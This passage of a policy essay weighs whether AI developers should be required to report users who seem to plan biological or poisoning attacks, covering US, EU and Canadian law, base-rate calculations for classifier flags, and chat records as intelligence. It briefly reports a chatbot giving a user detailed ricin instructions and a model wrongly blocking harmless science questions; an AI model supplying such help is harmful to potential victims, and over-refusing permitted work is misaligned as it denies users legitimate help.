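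The developer should probably not contact the business partner directly. US law would not let it show him the messages, and a stranger's unexplained warning could lead him to phone the suspect. The police can explain the danger and move him somewhere safe. The developer doesn't have to notify the suspect before calling any of these police forces.

The conflict between the two legal systems is worse if the man is not about to act. Suppose he has spent three months asking how to make the toxin and complaining about his partner, but has not made it yet. That may be enough for a suspicion under Article 18, which would oblige the developer to tell the German police. But it is probably not an emergency under US law, so the developer might not be allowed to share his messages with anyone, including the FBI. The developer could reduce the problem by having its Irish subsidiary store European users'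 chats and make the reports. However, an American court might still apply US law if the parent company in California controlled the data.

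## Should developers be required to report?

No US federal statute requires a developer to report a user it suspects of biological misuse. Van Dort found no American law requiring online services to report even credible, serious threats to the police. Concealing a federal felony is a crime, but a company commits it only by actively hiding the felony, not by staying silent.

State law adds very little. Ohio makes it an offence to knowingly fail to report a felony, and Colorado requires companies and individuals to report crimes but sets no penalty. Both laws concern crimes that have already happened or are in progress, and a user who has only asked a chatbot about microbes has probably not committed a crime. No state appears to have a law aimed at AI users who seem to be planning a biological attack.

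There is a good case for a narrow duty to report when a reviewer has read evidence that a user wants to hurt people and is getting closer to being able to do it with a pathogen or toxin. A duty to report everyone who asks suspicious questions about biology would probably do more harm than good.

### What the new AI laws cover

Recent laws on AI safety require developers to tell governments about dangerous models and accidents, but contain little about dangerous users. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Examples include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophe that the model helped to cause. A biological attack could qualify if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, but a report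 made after the attack could only help investigators. SB 53 also exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never see them.

New York's RAISE Act covers similar incidents and gives developers 72 hours to report them. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines a "child safety incident" by how a chatbot behaves towards a minor, so it wouldn't cover a minor who asks the chatbot about poisons in order to hurt somebody else.

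In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act takes much the same approach as California. It would also stop states from creating new duties to report incidents involving catastrophic risks from AI, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the Act passed, a developer could argue that a state can't require it to report users who plan biological attacks. The state could reply that the Act still lets it regulate how people use AI. It isn't clear from the summary which argument would win.

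The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) comes closest to covering users. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June and called it an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department if, for example, it learned that a model could materially help people make or obtain biological weapons. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and LegiScan's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), lists no amendments.

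The duty to report depends on what the model can do, but two provisions could lead developers to report users. A developer would have to report near misses, including cases where serious harm was likely and only "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user" prevented it. Each report would also have to include any known or suspected "threat actor", and the department could pass the report to the police and intelligence agencies.

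If a chatbot gave a user a workable plan for a biological weapon, and the developer concluded that only the user's lack of skill had prevented a disaster, the bill would require the developer to report the failure and might require it to describe the user. But the bill doesn't amend the Stored Communications Act, so it is unclear whether the developer could name the user or quote the chats outside an emergency. The bill also wouldn't cover most poisonings, because helping one person poison a spouse is unlikely to count as a serious risk to national security or public safety.

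### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Companies that run large chatbots would have to send the commission a digital safety plan and publish most of it. The plan would have to give the "criteria and processes, if any" that a company uses to decide whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another police force about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone else.

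The words "if any" mean that a company with no criteria could say so and still comply. Nothing in the bill requires it to contact the police. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) also reads the text as a duty to publish policies and statistics.

The bill's description of a reportable case suits biology well. It requires "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious bodily harm and doesn't mention imminence, so it could cover a user who is a year away from finishing a weapon.

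Companies would also have to tell the Commission how often they notified the police, which forces they notified and in what circumstances. The published version would have to leave out the circumstances and anything else that could prejudice an investigation, so Canadians would learn the number of referrals but perhaps not how many concerned biology. Parliament could fix this by requiring a published count for each type of harm, which would be very unlikely to expose an investigation unless the numbers were tiny.

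After consulting the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, the Commission must also issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP and what they should send. The guidelines wouldn't be binding, but a company that ignored them would struggle to defend itself against a negligence claim after an attack. The guidelines may matter more than the published criteria. The Commission could also use them to explain what counts as a reasonable suspicion when a user asks about a pathogen, which no developer has done in public.

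The bill's requirement that chatbots interrupt dangerous conversations could hinder a biological investigation. If a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. This is a good response to someone who is desperate or furious, but it would also tell someone planning a poisoning that the company had noticed him, before a reviewer had opened the case.

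Canada's bill requires the government to start reviewing the law within three years of the review provision taking effect, and the report on that review must recommend whether to make companies notify the police. Reuters' *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* (2026) reports that officials expected passing the bill to take a year and setting up the regulator another 18 months. On that schedule, the recommendation might not arrive until the early 2030s.

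The bill is now before the House of Commons heritage committee. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. By 5 December it had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument has been about the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

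British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill but said it fell short of what the province had sought, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). By September she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported.

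### Duties that other businesses and professionals have

Many businesses and professionals already report people they suspect of something. The table gives five examples, the last of which is voluntary.

| Who reports | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Protection for the reporter | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US online services, about child sexual abuse | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards it to police | Broad immunity from lawsuits | About 20.5 million reports in 2024 |
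| US banks and other financial firms | A transaction, usually of at least $5,000, that the firm suspects involves crime | The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury | Immunity from lawsuits; the firm may not tell the customer | About 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year |
| Therapists in California | A patient's serious threat against an identifiable victim | The victim and the police | Immunity for a therapist who warns both | No national count |
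| EU sellers of chemicals used in home-made explosives | Reasonable grounds to suspect that a buyer wants to make explosives | A national contact point, within 24 hours | Depends on national law | No single EU count |
| US companies that make DNA to order, voluntarily | An order whose purpose the company can't establish | The FBI | None specific to these reports | No public total |

Van Dort proposes as a model the child abuse reporting law, which sets fines of up to $850,000 for the largest services that fail to report. But that law mostly concerns images that are illegal in themselves. A company that learns only that someone may be planning an offence involving such images may report it but doesn't have to. A duty to report biological plots would apply almost entirely to suspected plans of that kind, so Congress would be requiring much more of developers than it now requires of online services.

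Banks are required to report customers on suspicion. A bank can face a large penalty for missing a money launderer and almost none for reporting a harmless customer, so it has a strong incentive to report when in doubt. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks and found that law enforcement followed up a median of about 4% of their reports. The share of reports that are useful is probably higher, because banks want lighter rules and so have an interest in a low figure, and because investigators also search the reports without contacting the bank. The survey still suggests that a duty based on suspicion produces a great many reports that nobody acts on.

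The therapists' duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a psychologist at the university's Berkeley campus that he was going to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Two months later he killed Tarasoff. Nobody had warned her or her family. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim.

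The case shows that calling the police may not be enough. The psychologist also knew much more than a developer would, because he had treated the student in person and could judge his state of mind. A developer's reviewer has only a transcript written by someone she has never met.

The rules on explosives and DNA are a closer comparison for biological misuse, because they concern people trying to obtain something dangerous. A seller can ask what the buyer wants it for and usually has a delivery address. Under 2023 guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, DNA companies should contact the FBI about orders when they can't resolve their concerns, but they don't have to. It would be odd for Congress to force a chatbot company to report questions about a virus while a company that received a suspicious order for the virus's DNA could lawfully say nothing. If Congress wants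 a reporting duty in biology, it should start with DNA orders, which are rarer than questions and better evidence of a plan.

### The case for a duty

The simplest argument for a duty to report is that companies shouldn't make up their own rules. Van Dort notes that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's posts before the company decided not to report her. They had a company policy to guide them but no legal standard. A different developer might have reported her, and a user's life or privacy shouldn't depend on which chatbot they use. A duty would reduce this inconsistency only if it were fairly precise, since companies can easily disagree about what "credible" means.

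A duty to report could also give developers legal cover. British Columbia's premier wanted a reporting threshold partly for this reason. The legal risk is greater in biology, where American law may forbid reporting a plot that is months from completion. Any duty would need an exception to the Stored Communications Act and protection for developers who make honest mistakes. The need for legal cover is an excellent reason for Congress to provide both, but a weak reason to make reporting compulsory, since Congress could provide them without requiring anyone to report.

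Accountability is a better reason to require reporting. OpenAI apparently broke no law by telling nobody about the user who had spoken of killing their parents. If the parents had died, their relatives could have sued, but only afterwards, and the lawsuit might have taken years. If a regulator could fine companies for not reporting such cases, they would have a reason to act beforehand. Van Dort makes a similar point about leaving the public to the "whims of providers".

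Van Dort also expects companies to adapt easily, because the EU's Digital Services Act already contains a duty to report threats to life. This argument is less convincing, because lawyers still disagree about whether that duty applies to chatbots, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a count of reports made under it. The European experience is therefore not yet evidence that a duty works.

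### The case against a duty

The most detailed case against a duty to report is *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* by Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in Canada. Diab argues that developers lack the context to tell a real threat from fiction, role-play or venting. Even clinicians, who know a patient's history and whether the patient has access to weapons, find this hard. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police had made several mental-health calls to the shooter's home and had seized guns from the household, while OpenAI had only the chats.

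These facts can also support a duty to report. The police knew about the guns and the hospital stays, but they didn't know that the teenager had been describing gun violence to ChatGPT. They would have learned this from a report. A report can be useful even if the developer hasn't established that the threat is real, as long as the people who receive it have time to investigate.

The difficulty with requiring reports is the police time they would take up. Diab expects companies with a legal duty to report to be overcautious and send police many ambiguous cases, and the experience of banks suggests he is right. Real biological attackers are so rare that even a good classifier would flag mostly harmless people. Police who receive hundreds of worthless reports about biology students will also take the next one less seriously.

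Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, thinks even Bill C-34 would lead to over-reporting. In Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that vague obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to disclose more chats to the police. He overstates the threat of fines, because the bill doesn't penalise a company for failing to notify anyone. But he is right that a chatbot can't interrupt every user who expresses an intention to kill unless software monitors all conversations. The bill says it doesn't require companies to search for harmful content, but that won't reassure users much if companies have to monitor conversations anyway.

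Legislators could reduce over-reporting by making a company liable only if an employee had read the evidence and the company knowingly failed to report it. A classifier's flag alone would then create no duty to report. The regulator could also check a sample of reports each year and criticise companies that send useless ones.

Privacy is harder to protect through careful drafting. Diab worries that people who use chatbots to think through painful feelings will stop if anything they type might lead to a police report. There is some evidence for this from therapy. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims were associated with about 5% more homicides. One explanation is that dangerous patients stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists avoided treating them, but this is a single study and can't show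 whether either happened. A chatbot is also no substitute for a therapist, so less would be lost if a violent person stopped talking to one, but the developer would then have nothing to report.

*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a Canadian policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, calls reporting a last resort that works only once harm is imminent, and says the law should concentrate on how companies design their models. Withholding a recipe for a toxin is better than supplying it and reporting the user, but a refusal doesn't stop the user from trying elsewhere. In biology, a report can also come long before harm is imminent, unless the law copies the test that companies use for shootings.

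A reporting duty could also put evidence at risk in court if it made companies scan chats for the police, because the Fourth Amendment cases suggest that this could turn them into government agents. Geist (2026) recalls critics making a similar complaint about Canada's abandoned 2021 proposal, which combined monitoring with tight reporting deadlines. They said it would deputise companies as agents of law enforcement.

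If companies had to report only what they happened to find, those that looked hardest would carry the heaviest burden. Child abuse reporting already varies widely between companies. In 2023, Facebook made more than 17 million reports and Apple made 267. A developer could avoid a biological reporting duty by cutting its team of reviewers or moving more customers to zero data retention. Requiring developers to monitor users would close this loophole but bring back the constitutional problem. No proposal for a duty solves this well, which is a strong reason to keep the duty light enough that a company has little to gain by avoiding it.

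Opponents of a duty generally want one of two alternatives. One, which Diab favours, is agreements between governments and developers. In March 2026, OpenAI assured Canada's AI minister that it would set up a direct line to the RCMP, consult police and mental health experts about high-risk cases, and review old cases under its new rules. These steps are useful and began within weeks of the shooting, whereas a statute would have taken years. However, an agreement covers only the companies that sign it, and a company can lose interest once news coverage fades.

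In *Everything All At Once*, Geist (2026) prefers compulsory transparency and credits Bill C-34 for taking this approach despite pressure for mandatory reports. This makes sense as a first step, because nobody outside the companies knows how many biological cases they refer to authorities or how many they don't. But a government could ask developers for two years of figures and then decide whether to require reports, rather than waiting until the 2030s.

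### An expert tipline between companies and police

Van Dort proposes a compromise in which companies would send threatening content to a tipline. The tipline would consult an organisation of experts, who would decide whether to involve the police. Companies would no longer have to make the hardest decisions, and officers would visit fewer people who had done nothing wrong. Diab notes that Canada's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, already works in a similar way. Banks report suspicious transactions to it, and it decides what to pass on.

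A shared tipline suits biology better than violence in general. An experienced police officer can assess a threat to shoot someone, but hardly any local force employs a person who can tell whether a question about a virus belongs in an undergraduate course. A tipline could employ a few microbiologists and serve every developer. Its staff might also notice that the same person had asked three companies' chatbots for different parts of one plan, which no single company could see.

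Diab objects that the experts would still be working from fragments of conversation, and that companies would still have to scan everyone's chats to supply them. Companies would have to scan chats, but developers already do this for their own reasons. The objection about fragments is only partly true, because a tipline could collect more context than a company can. With the right legal powers, it could find out whether a user works at a laboratory or has tried to order a pathogen's DNA. But it would then be investigating people, and would need rules about whom it may investigate and on what evidence.

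Van Dort's version has a worse flaw, which is that companies would have to report whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat, even if nobody had read it first. In biology, this would overwhelm the experts with reports about homework and drug research. It would also create a large government-backed list of people who had asked awkward questions. A company's reviewer should read each case before sending it, and the tipline should promptly delete the reports it rejects.

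A tipline would need its own exception to the Stored Communications Act, at least if it were a private body, because the emergency exception allows disclosure only to a governmental entity. It would also have to work quickly or let developers bypass it in emergencies. If a user says he has put a toxin in his wife's food, the developer should call the police and tell the experts afterwards.

### Biology alone or all violence?

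A reporting duty limited to biology would be easier to manage than one covering violence in general, because there would be far fewer cases and a small group of specialists could learn to handle them. A pathogen that spreads could also kill many more people than a gunman could.

However, a reporting duty defined by subject would mostly affect people who work in that subject. A virologist would have a legal reason to worry about her chatbot that a historian wouldn't. The duty would also treat similar crimes differently. A man who planned to kill his wife with a plant toxin would be covered, but he might not be if he chose an industrial chemical or a gun. The woman in Charlotte allegedly looked up natural toxins and put prescription drugs in her husband's drink, so a biology law might have applied to only some of her chats.

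A reporting duty that covered all serious violence would avoid these oddities and include the shootings that led to the debate. But it would also apply to far more angry and unhappy people, and its standard would almost certainly come from gun cases. That standard would probably require an imminent threat, which would exclude the slow biological plots for which a duty is most useful.

The best design is probably a reporting duty that depends on what the user intends and has managed to do, applied first to biology. A developer would have to report when a reviewer had read a clear statement that the user wanted to hurt other people with a pathogen or toxin, and the user had either taken a practical step, such as trying to buy materials, or received an answer that would really help. The duty would apply whether the attack was a day or a year away. It would not cover scientists or students who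 showed no sign of malice, however alarming their work looked. Developers could still report other cases voluntarily where the law allowed it.

Such a duty would have covered the user who spoke of killing their parents and got detailed instructions for making ricin. It wouldn't have covered any of Anthropic's five cases, since the company didn't claim the scientists meant harm. It wouldn't cover the packing-plant man either, because the model refused to help him and he hasn't tried to buy anything. If he came back and ordered a culture under a false company name, the developer would have to report him that day.

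## How many flagged users would be real attackers?

Probably very few flagged users would be real attackers, unless the developer relies on much more than a classifier. Real attackers are so rare that even a tiny error rate among other users produces far more false flags than true ones. Rijo notes that OpenAI published no outcomes for its 200 referrals, so outsiders can't calculate the actual proportion.

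### An illustrative calculation

The base rate is the share of all users who are real attackers, and precision is the share of flagged users who are. A detector can catch nearly every attacker and still have very low precision, because precision also depends on how many harmless users it flags.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has one billion users and 100 of them are plotting a biological attack, a base rate of one in 10 million. A detector catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 plotters and about 100,000 harmless people, so its precision, the share of flagged users who are plotters, is about 0.1%. If the developer reported every flagged user, the police would investigate about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter.

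Now suppose staff review every flag and keep 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 89 plotters and 1,000 harmless people, so precision rises to about 8%, or one in 12. Reviewers have closed the cases of ten plotters, which brings the total missed to 11.

In terms of odds, the same calculation starts at 10 million to one against any particular user being a plotter. The detector is 9,900 times as likely to flag a plotter as a harmless user (99% divided by 0.01%), so a flag cuts the odds to about 1,000 to one. A reviewer is 90 times as likely to keep a true flag as a false one, so if the reviewer keeps the flag, the odds fall to about 11 to one. To reach even odds, the developer would need one more piece of evidence that is about 11 times as common among plotters as among the remaining harmless users.

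These steps assume that the reviewer learns something new. If she only rereads the alarming message that triggered the flag, she may make the same mistake as the software, and precision could be well below 8%.

An error rate of 0.01% per user is also optimistic, because classifiers check individual messages and people send many of them. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, and its errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 messages would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag. Among a billion such users, almost 100 million would be falsely flagged.

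Errors can be much more common than that on scientific questions. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) tested chatbots on 73 harmless science questions, worded as a novice would ask them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly blocked three of them (about 4%), which were about protein storage and bacterial growth. The test was small and used an older model.

### How many plotters are there?

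The table keeps the same detector and reviewers and changes only the number of plotters.

| Plotters among one billion users | Precision before review | True flags after review | False flags after review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 891 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 8,910 | 1,000 | 90% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because almost all users are harmless in each one. With only ten plotters, 99% of the people a developer reported would be harmless, even if its software and staff were excellent.

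The historical record suggests that the first two rows are the most realistic for terrorism. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes databases kept by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The main one, which covers mostly ideological violence by people and groups outside government, records 284 attacks or attempted attacks with unconventional weapons between 1990 and 2024. Only 28 of them used a biological agent, and every biological case since 2011 has used toxins, which can't spread from person to person. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites a similarly low count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019.

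Plotters outnumber attacks because many plots fail. Another START database, which includes ordinary criminals, lists 245 people worldwide who pursued or used biological agents between 1932 and 2024, or fewer than three a year. The true number must be higher, since the database relies on public sources and leaves out people nobody identified. Chatbots may also encourage people who would once have given up. But the record would have to be a very poor guide for 1,000 people to be plotting with pathogens at once.

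Poisoners may be much more common than people planning a massacre. The terrorism data would normally exclude a man who wants to poison his wife, and START's database of purely criminal cases is a prototype with 71 events. Every biological case in that database involved a toxin. A developer's precision will be higher if it counts anyone who intends to poison somebody as a real attacker than if it counts only people planning a massacre. Developers that publish a precision figure should therefore say whom they counted.

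Some users who would never have managed a biological attack are still dangerous. Binder found 32 abandoned plots to use unconventional weapons, 12 of which led to plots with conventional ones. In 2016, for example, a British couple planned to use ricin and then turned to a bomb. A developer that counted the couple as a false alarm would underestimate the value of reporting them.

### Lessons from counterterrorism

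Counterterrorism researchers have faced the same base-rate problem for decades. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimates that about three people per 100 million become global jihadi terrorists in the West each year. The illustrative calculation's assumption of ten plotters per 100 million users is high by comparison. Sageman argues that imperfect warning signs will mostly pick out sympathisers who never turn to violence. The nearest equivalent on a chatbot is probably someone who writes hateful things about his managers but never acts on them.

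The rarity of attackers also makes a detector hard to build. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) notes that companies can train fraud software on many thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) concludes that machine learning on bulk data is unlikely to pinpoint terrorists.

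The US National Security Agency had this problem with a program that looked for terrorists in phone data. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the agency had data on just seven known terrorists. It gave the software the data on six of them and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. AI developers may have even fewer examples of real biological attackers, so they have to test their classifiers largely on prompts that experts invent. No developer could currently verify that its classifier catches 99% of plotters.

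Jonas and Harper also describe a search by Hank Asher, who owned a data company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Asher searched American records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including their religion and ethnicity. His final list of 1,200 people contained five of the hijackers, a precision of about 0.4%, even though he already knew who had carried out the attacks. Munk (2017) reviewed the research on algorithms for finding terrorists in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*. The ratio in that title is about 100 times worse than the ratio for the unreviewed flags above.

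Taipale (2007) defended prediction before the US Senate, arguing that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that well-designed technology and policy could reconcile them with privacy. Low precision can be tolerable if the next step takes little effort and does little harm. The European Union's automated screening of air passengers wrongly identifies five of every six people it flags, according to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital rights network EDRi. EDRi considers this ample evidence that the screening is unsuitable. But one correct flag in six would be a respectable result if an official could clear the other five from a desk without stopping them at the airport.

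Chats can also be much better evidence than phone or travel records. Very few harmless people tell a chatbot that they want to kill their parents and ask for a poison, so a detector that looks for both could do far better than Asher's search, though mainly with users careless enough to reveal their intent.

### What bans and appeals reveal about errors

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans from January to June 2026. That was 10.6% of the 398,000 appeals and 0.4% of all 11.4 million bans, but neither percentage is an error rate for biology.

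Anthropic doesn't publish a separate figure for biology. If biology accounted for only a few thousand bans, Anthropic could be wrong about half of them without noticeably changing either percentage.

Users who appeal are also a biased sample of those banned. A harmless student may not bother, while a reseller with a business to protect may appeal every time. An upheld ban doesn't mean that Anthropic caught an attacker, because a virologist can break its regional rules without intending any harm. The figures also don't show how many attackers Anthropic missed.

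A developer could measure the precision of its biology referrals by tracking what happened after each one, though some cases would remain unclear even if the police shared their findings. If officers visit a man and he never poisons anyone, they may have stopped him, or he may have been harmless all along.

### What a false referral costs

In the illustrative calculation, the developer refers 89 plotters and 1,000 harmless people. Many people would accept that if the police made discreet inquiries and prevented even a few attacks. It is much harder to accept if officers arrive armed or hold suspects for weeks. The Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported spent 54 days in custody. That report may not have been a mistake, but an innocent person could be held for just as long.

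A scientist under investigation could lose access to her laboratory while her employer works out what happened. A foreign researcher might also fear losing her visa. Even if the police clear her within a day, her colleagues may remember the visit. Students would have a harder time defending themselves because they have no publications or laboratory director to vouch for them, and a university might suspend a student as a precaution before the police finish investigating.

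If developers report people who test safeguards independently, some will stop testing and others will stop telling developers what they find. Attackers could then use weaknesses that a tester would have reported.

Mistaken bans also do damage. OpenAI said in April that when it bans someone over violence, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A researcher could lose a tool she uses every day. She can appeal the ban, but she would have no chance to explain herself if a company secretly referred her to the police.

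A police visit can be dangerous when the user is in a mental health crisis. Futurism noted that American police killed a man in 2025 during a breakdown linked to his use of AI. No developer's report is known to have prompted that visit, but some people who write alarming things to chatbots will be in a similar state.

False referrals can also affect people who are never reported. Diab offers no data for the prediction that fear of the police will change what people tell chatbots, but there is some evidence from other online services. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. Confiding in a chatbot is much more personal than reading an encyclopedia, so the effect on chatbot users could be larger.

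Some of that caution would be welcome, since it might deter a poisoner. But a serious plotter has more reason to leave than anyone else, and can switch to an open-weight model whose developer can't see their conversations. If plotters leave while students and scientists stay, the base rate falls, and so does the share of flagged users who are real attackers.

### How to reduce the errors

Behaviour over time should help the most. Suppose reviewers also look for signs that a user has tried to obtain materials or get into a laboratory, and find them for 80% of the remaining plotters and 5% of the harmless people (again, invented percentages). The developer would then refer about 71 plotters and 50 harmless people, for a precision of 59%. But it would drop 18 more plotters, some of whom just hadn't mentioned their purchases, so it should keep watching those accounts instead of closing the cases.

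Account signals are weaker evidence against a user, but reviewers can use them to clear people. If payment records and months of ordinary coursework support a student's explanation, a reviewer can close the case without involving anyone else.

Expert review is affordable at this scale. If each of the 100,000 flags took 15 minutes, the work would occupy about 14 full-time staff for a year. A microbiologist could quickly dismiss many questions that would alarm a generalist. The bigger danger is that reviewers who see 1,000 harmless cases for every real one may come to expect every case to be harmless. Developers could add realistic test cases to the queue, as airports do with images of weapons on baggage scanners, and measure how many the reviewers catch.

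Verified access would remove many false flags before anyone reviewed them. A scientist would prove her identity and workplace, and the developer would stop treating her subject as suspicious in itself. Suppose working scientists account for 60,000 of the 100,000 false flags, and verification prevents 90% of those. Reviewers would then face 46,000 false flags and pass on about 460. Precision would double to about 16% if they still caught 89 plotters. Testers could register the same way before they start.

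Many legitimate users would still lack verification, including students, amateurs and scientists at small institutions abroad. A developer shouldn't hold that against them, or a programme meant to protect biologists would leave everyone outside it worse off. The developer must also keep monitoring the people it has verified. Binder reports that sophisticated pursuit or use of biological agents is extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders, who are the people most likely to pass an identity check. A verified virologist should be free to ask detailed questions about viruses, but if she writes that she wants to infect her colleagues, her credentials make the threat more credible.

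## Could chatbot records become an intelligence source on would-be attackers?

Chatbot records could probably help governments understand foreign research programmes, because a developer can sometimes see what a laboratory plans to do before the work begins. They would be much less useful for finding lone attackers, since most of the people whose chats the developer would read are harmless, and attackers who learn of the monitoring can switch to other tools.

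### What developers can see

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic argued for using chats as an intelligence source on would-be attackers. It wrote that developers will keep gaining insight into threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack".

The best example comes from rocketry. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Their test launch apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Investigators have usually had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. In this case, Anthropic had a record of the failure the same day, although it does not say how soon its staff read it. Biological experiments often fail too, and someone who asks for help with a failed one has clearly moved from reading to experimenting.

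Users also give away secrets without meaning to. Even the toxin researcher who wanted vague progress reports revealed to Anthropic what kinds of toxin and virus the work involved.

Other secrets came from people who had never chosen to use Claude. In requests that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded, Anthropic found working login details for a Russian government database and surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu. Intelligence agencies would want such material, so a developer should decide what it will pass on before it finds any.

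The broadest evidence is from a 30-day sweep of state-linked activity. Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Those with dual-use potential covered diverse topics, and Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

The sweep shows that a developer can quickly compile a list of research projects, but not that a government would learn anything new from it. Intelligence agencies can already read the papers scientists publish, and Anthropic has not said how many of the 35 were worrying or whether any government already knew about them.

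Chats are more valuable when they reveal information missing from the papers. In the project on a mosquito-borne virus, the original grant application proposed making the virus more harmful, but later research documents described the changes mainly as a loss of function. Someone who read only the later documents might have thought the work was fairly safe.

### Three kinds of intelligence

To act on a lead, police need the user's identity, the relevant messages and some evidence of intent. Chats are often better evidence than search records. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence, is there a duty to warn?* (2026), a former OpenAI employee named Marple calls a Google search for "how to bomb" extremely cryptic and says a conversation contains much more information. He also warns of false positives, such as novelists and researchers who invent credible threats to test a chatbot.

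Developers can already refer suspected attackers to authorities. A separate intelligence programme would add little unless it connected one person's accounts across several companies. It would also need to be far more precise than a classifier, because few of the users a classifier flags are real attackers.

Building a picture of a programme requires chats from several users over weeks or months, a specialist who understands the science, and some knowledge of the institution, but usually not the scientists' names. The chats are much more informative alongside other evidence. For example, Anthropic was more concerned about the venom project because international compliance assessments had already raised doubts about work on that class of toxins in the same place.

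Learning about foreign laboratories' programmes is the most promising use of chat records. Their plans are hard to learn by other means, and a mistake about a programme is less likely than a mistake about an individual to send police to somebody's home. It can still do harm, for instance if it leads a government to impose sanctions on a vaccine institute.

A developer could compile statistics on demand for dangerous knowledge without identifying any users. It could count how many people ask about a type of toxin, track whether the number is rising, and record which cover stories they use. Health officials could use the figures to decide which poisonings hospitals should be ready to recognise, and other developers could test their models against the most common cover stories.

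A rise in questions would be weak evidence of a rise in plots, since a television drama about a poisoning could also prompt more questions. Google had a similar problem when it tried to estimate flu cases from searches. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was about twice the official figure, and heavy news coverage was one suspected cause. Google's estimates could be checked against official flu figures, but nobody has a reliable count of biological plots.

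### How much can Clio count?

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. The company now calls the system Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation in a sample and notes features such as the topic, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar conversations and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes summaries that contain private information.

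Clio is cheap and fairly accurate. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, and in a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, it put 94% in the right broad category. Developers could therefore use it to give officials a rough estimate of how many people ask about toxins for coursework, fiction or pest control.

Clio is much worse at finding rare behaviour, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. If 100 of a chatbot's billion users were plotting an attack, a random sample of 250,000 users would have about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. If it did, Clio would probably drop the plotter's conversation because too few others resembled it. This filtering is meant to protect privacy, but it also prevents Clio from revealing a lone plotter.

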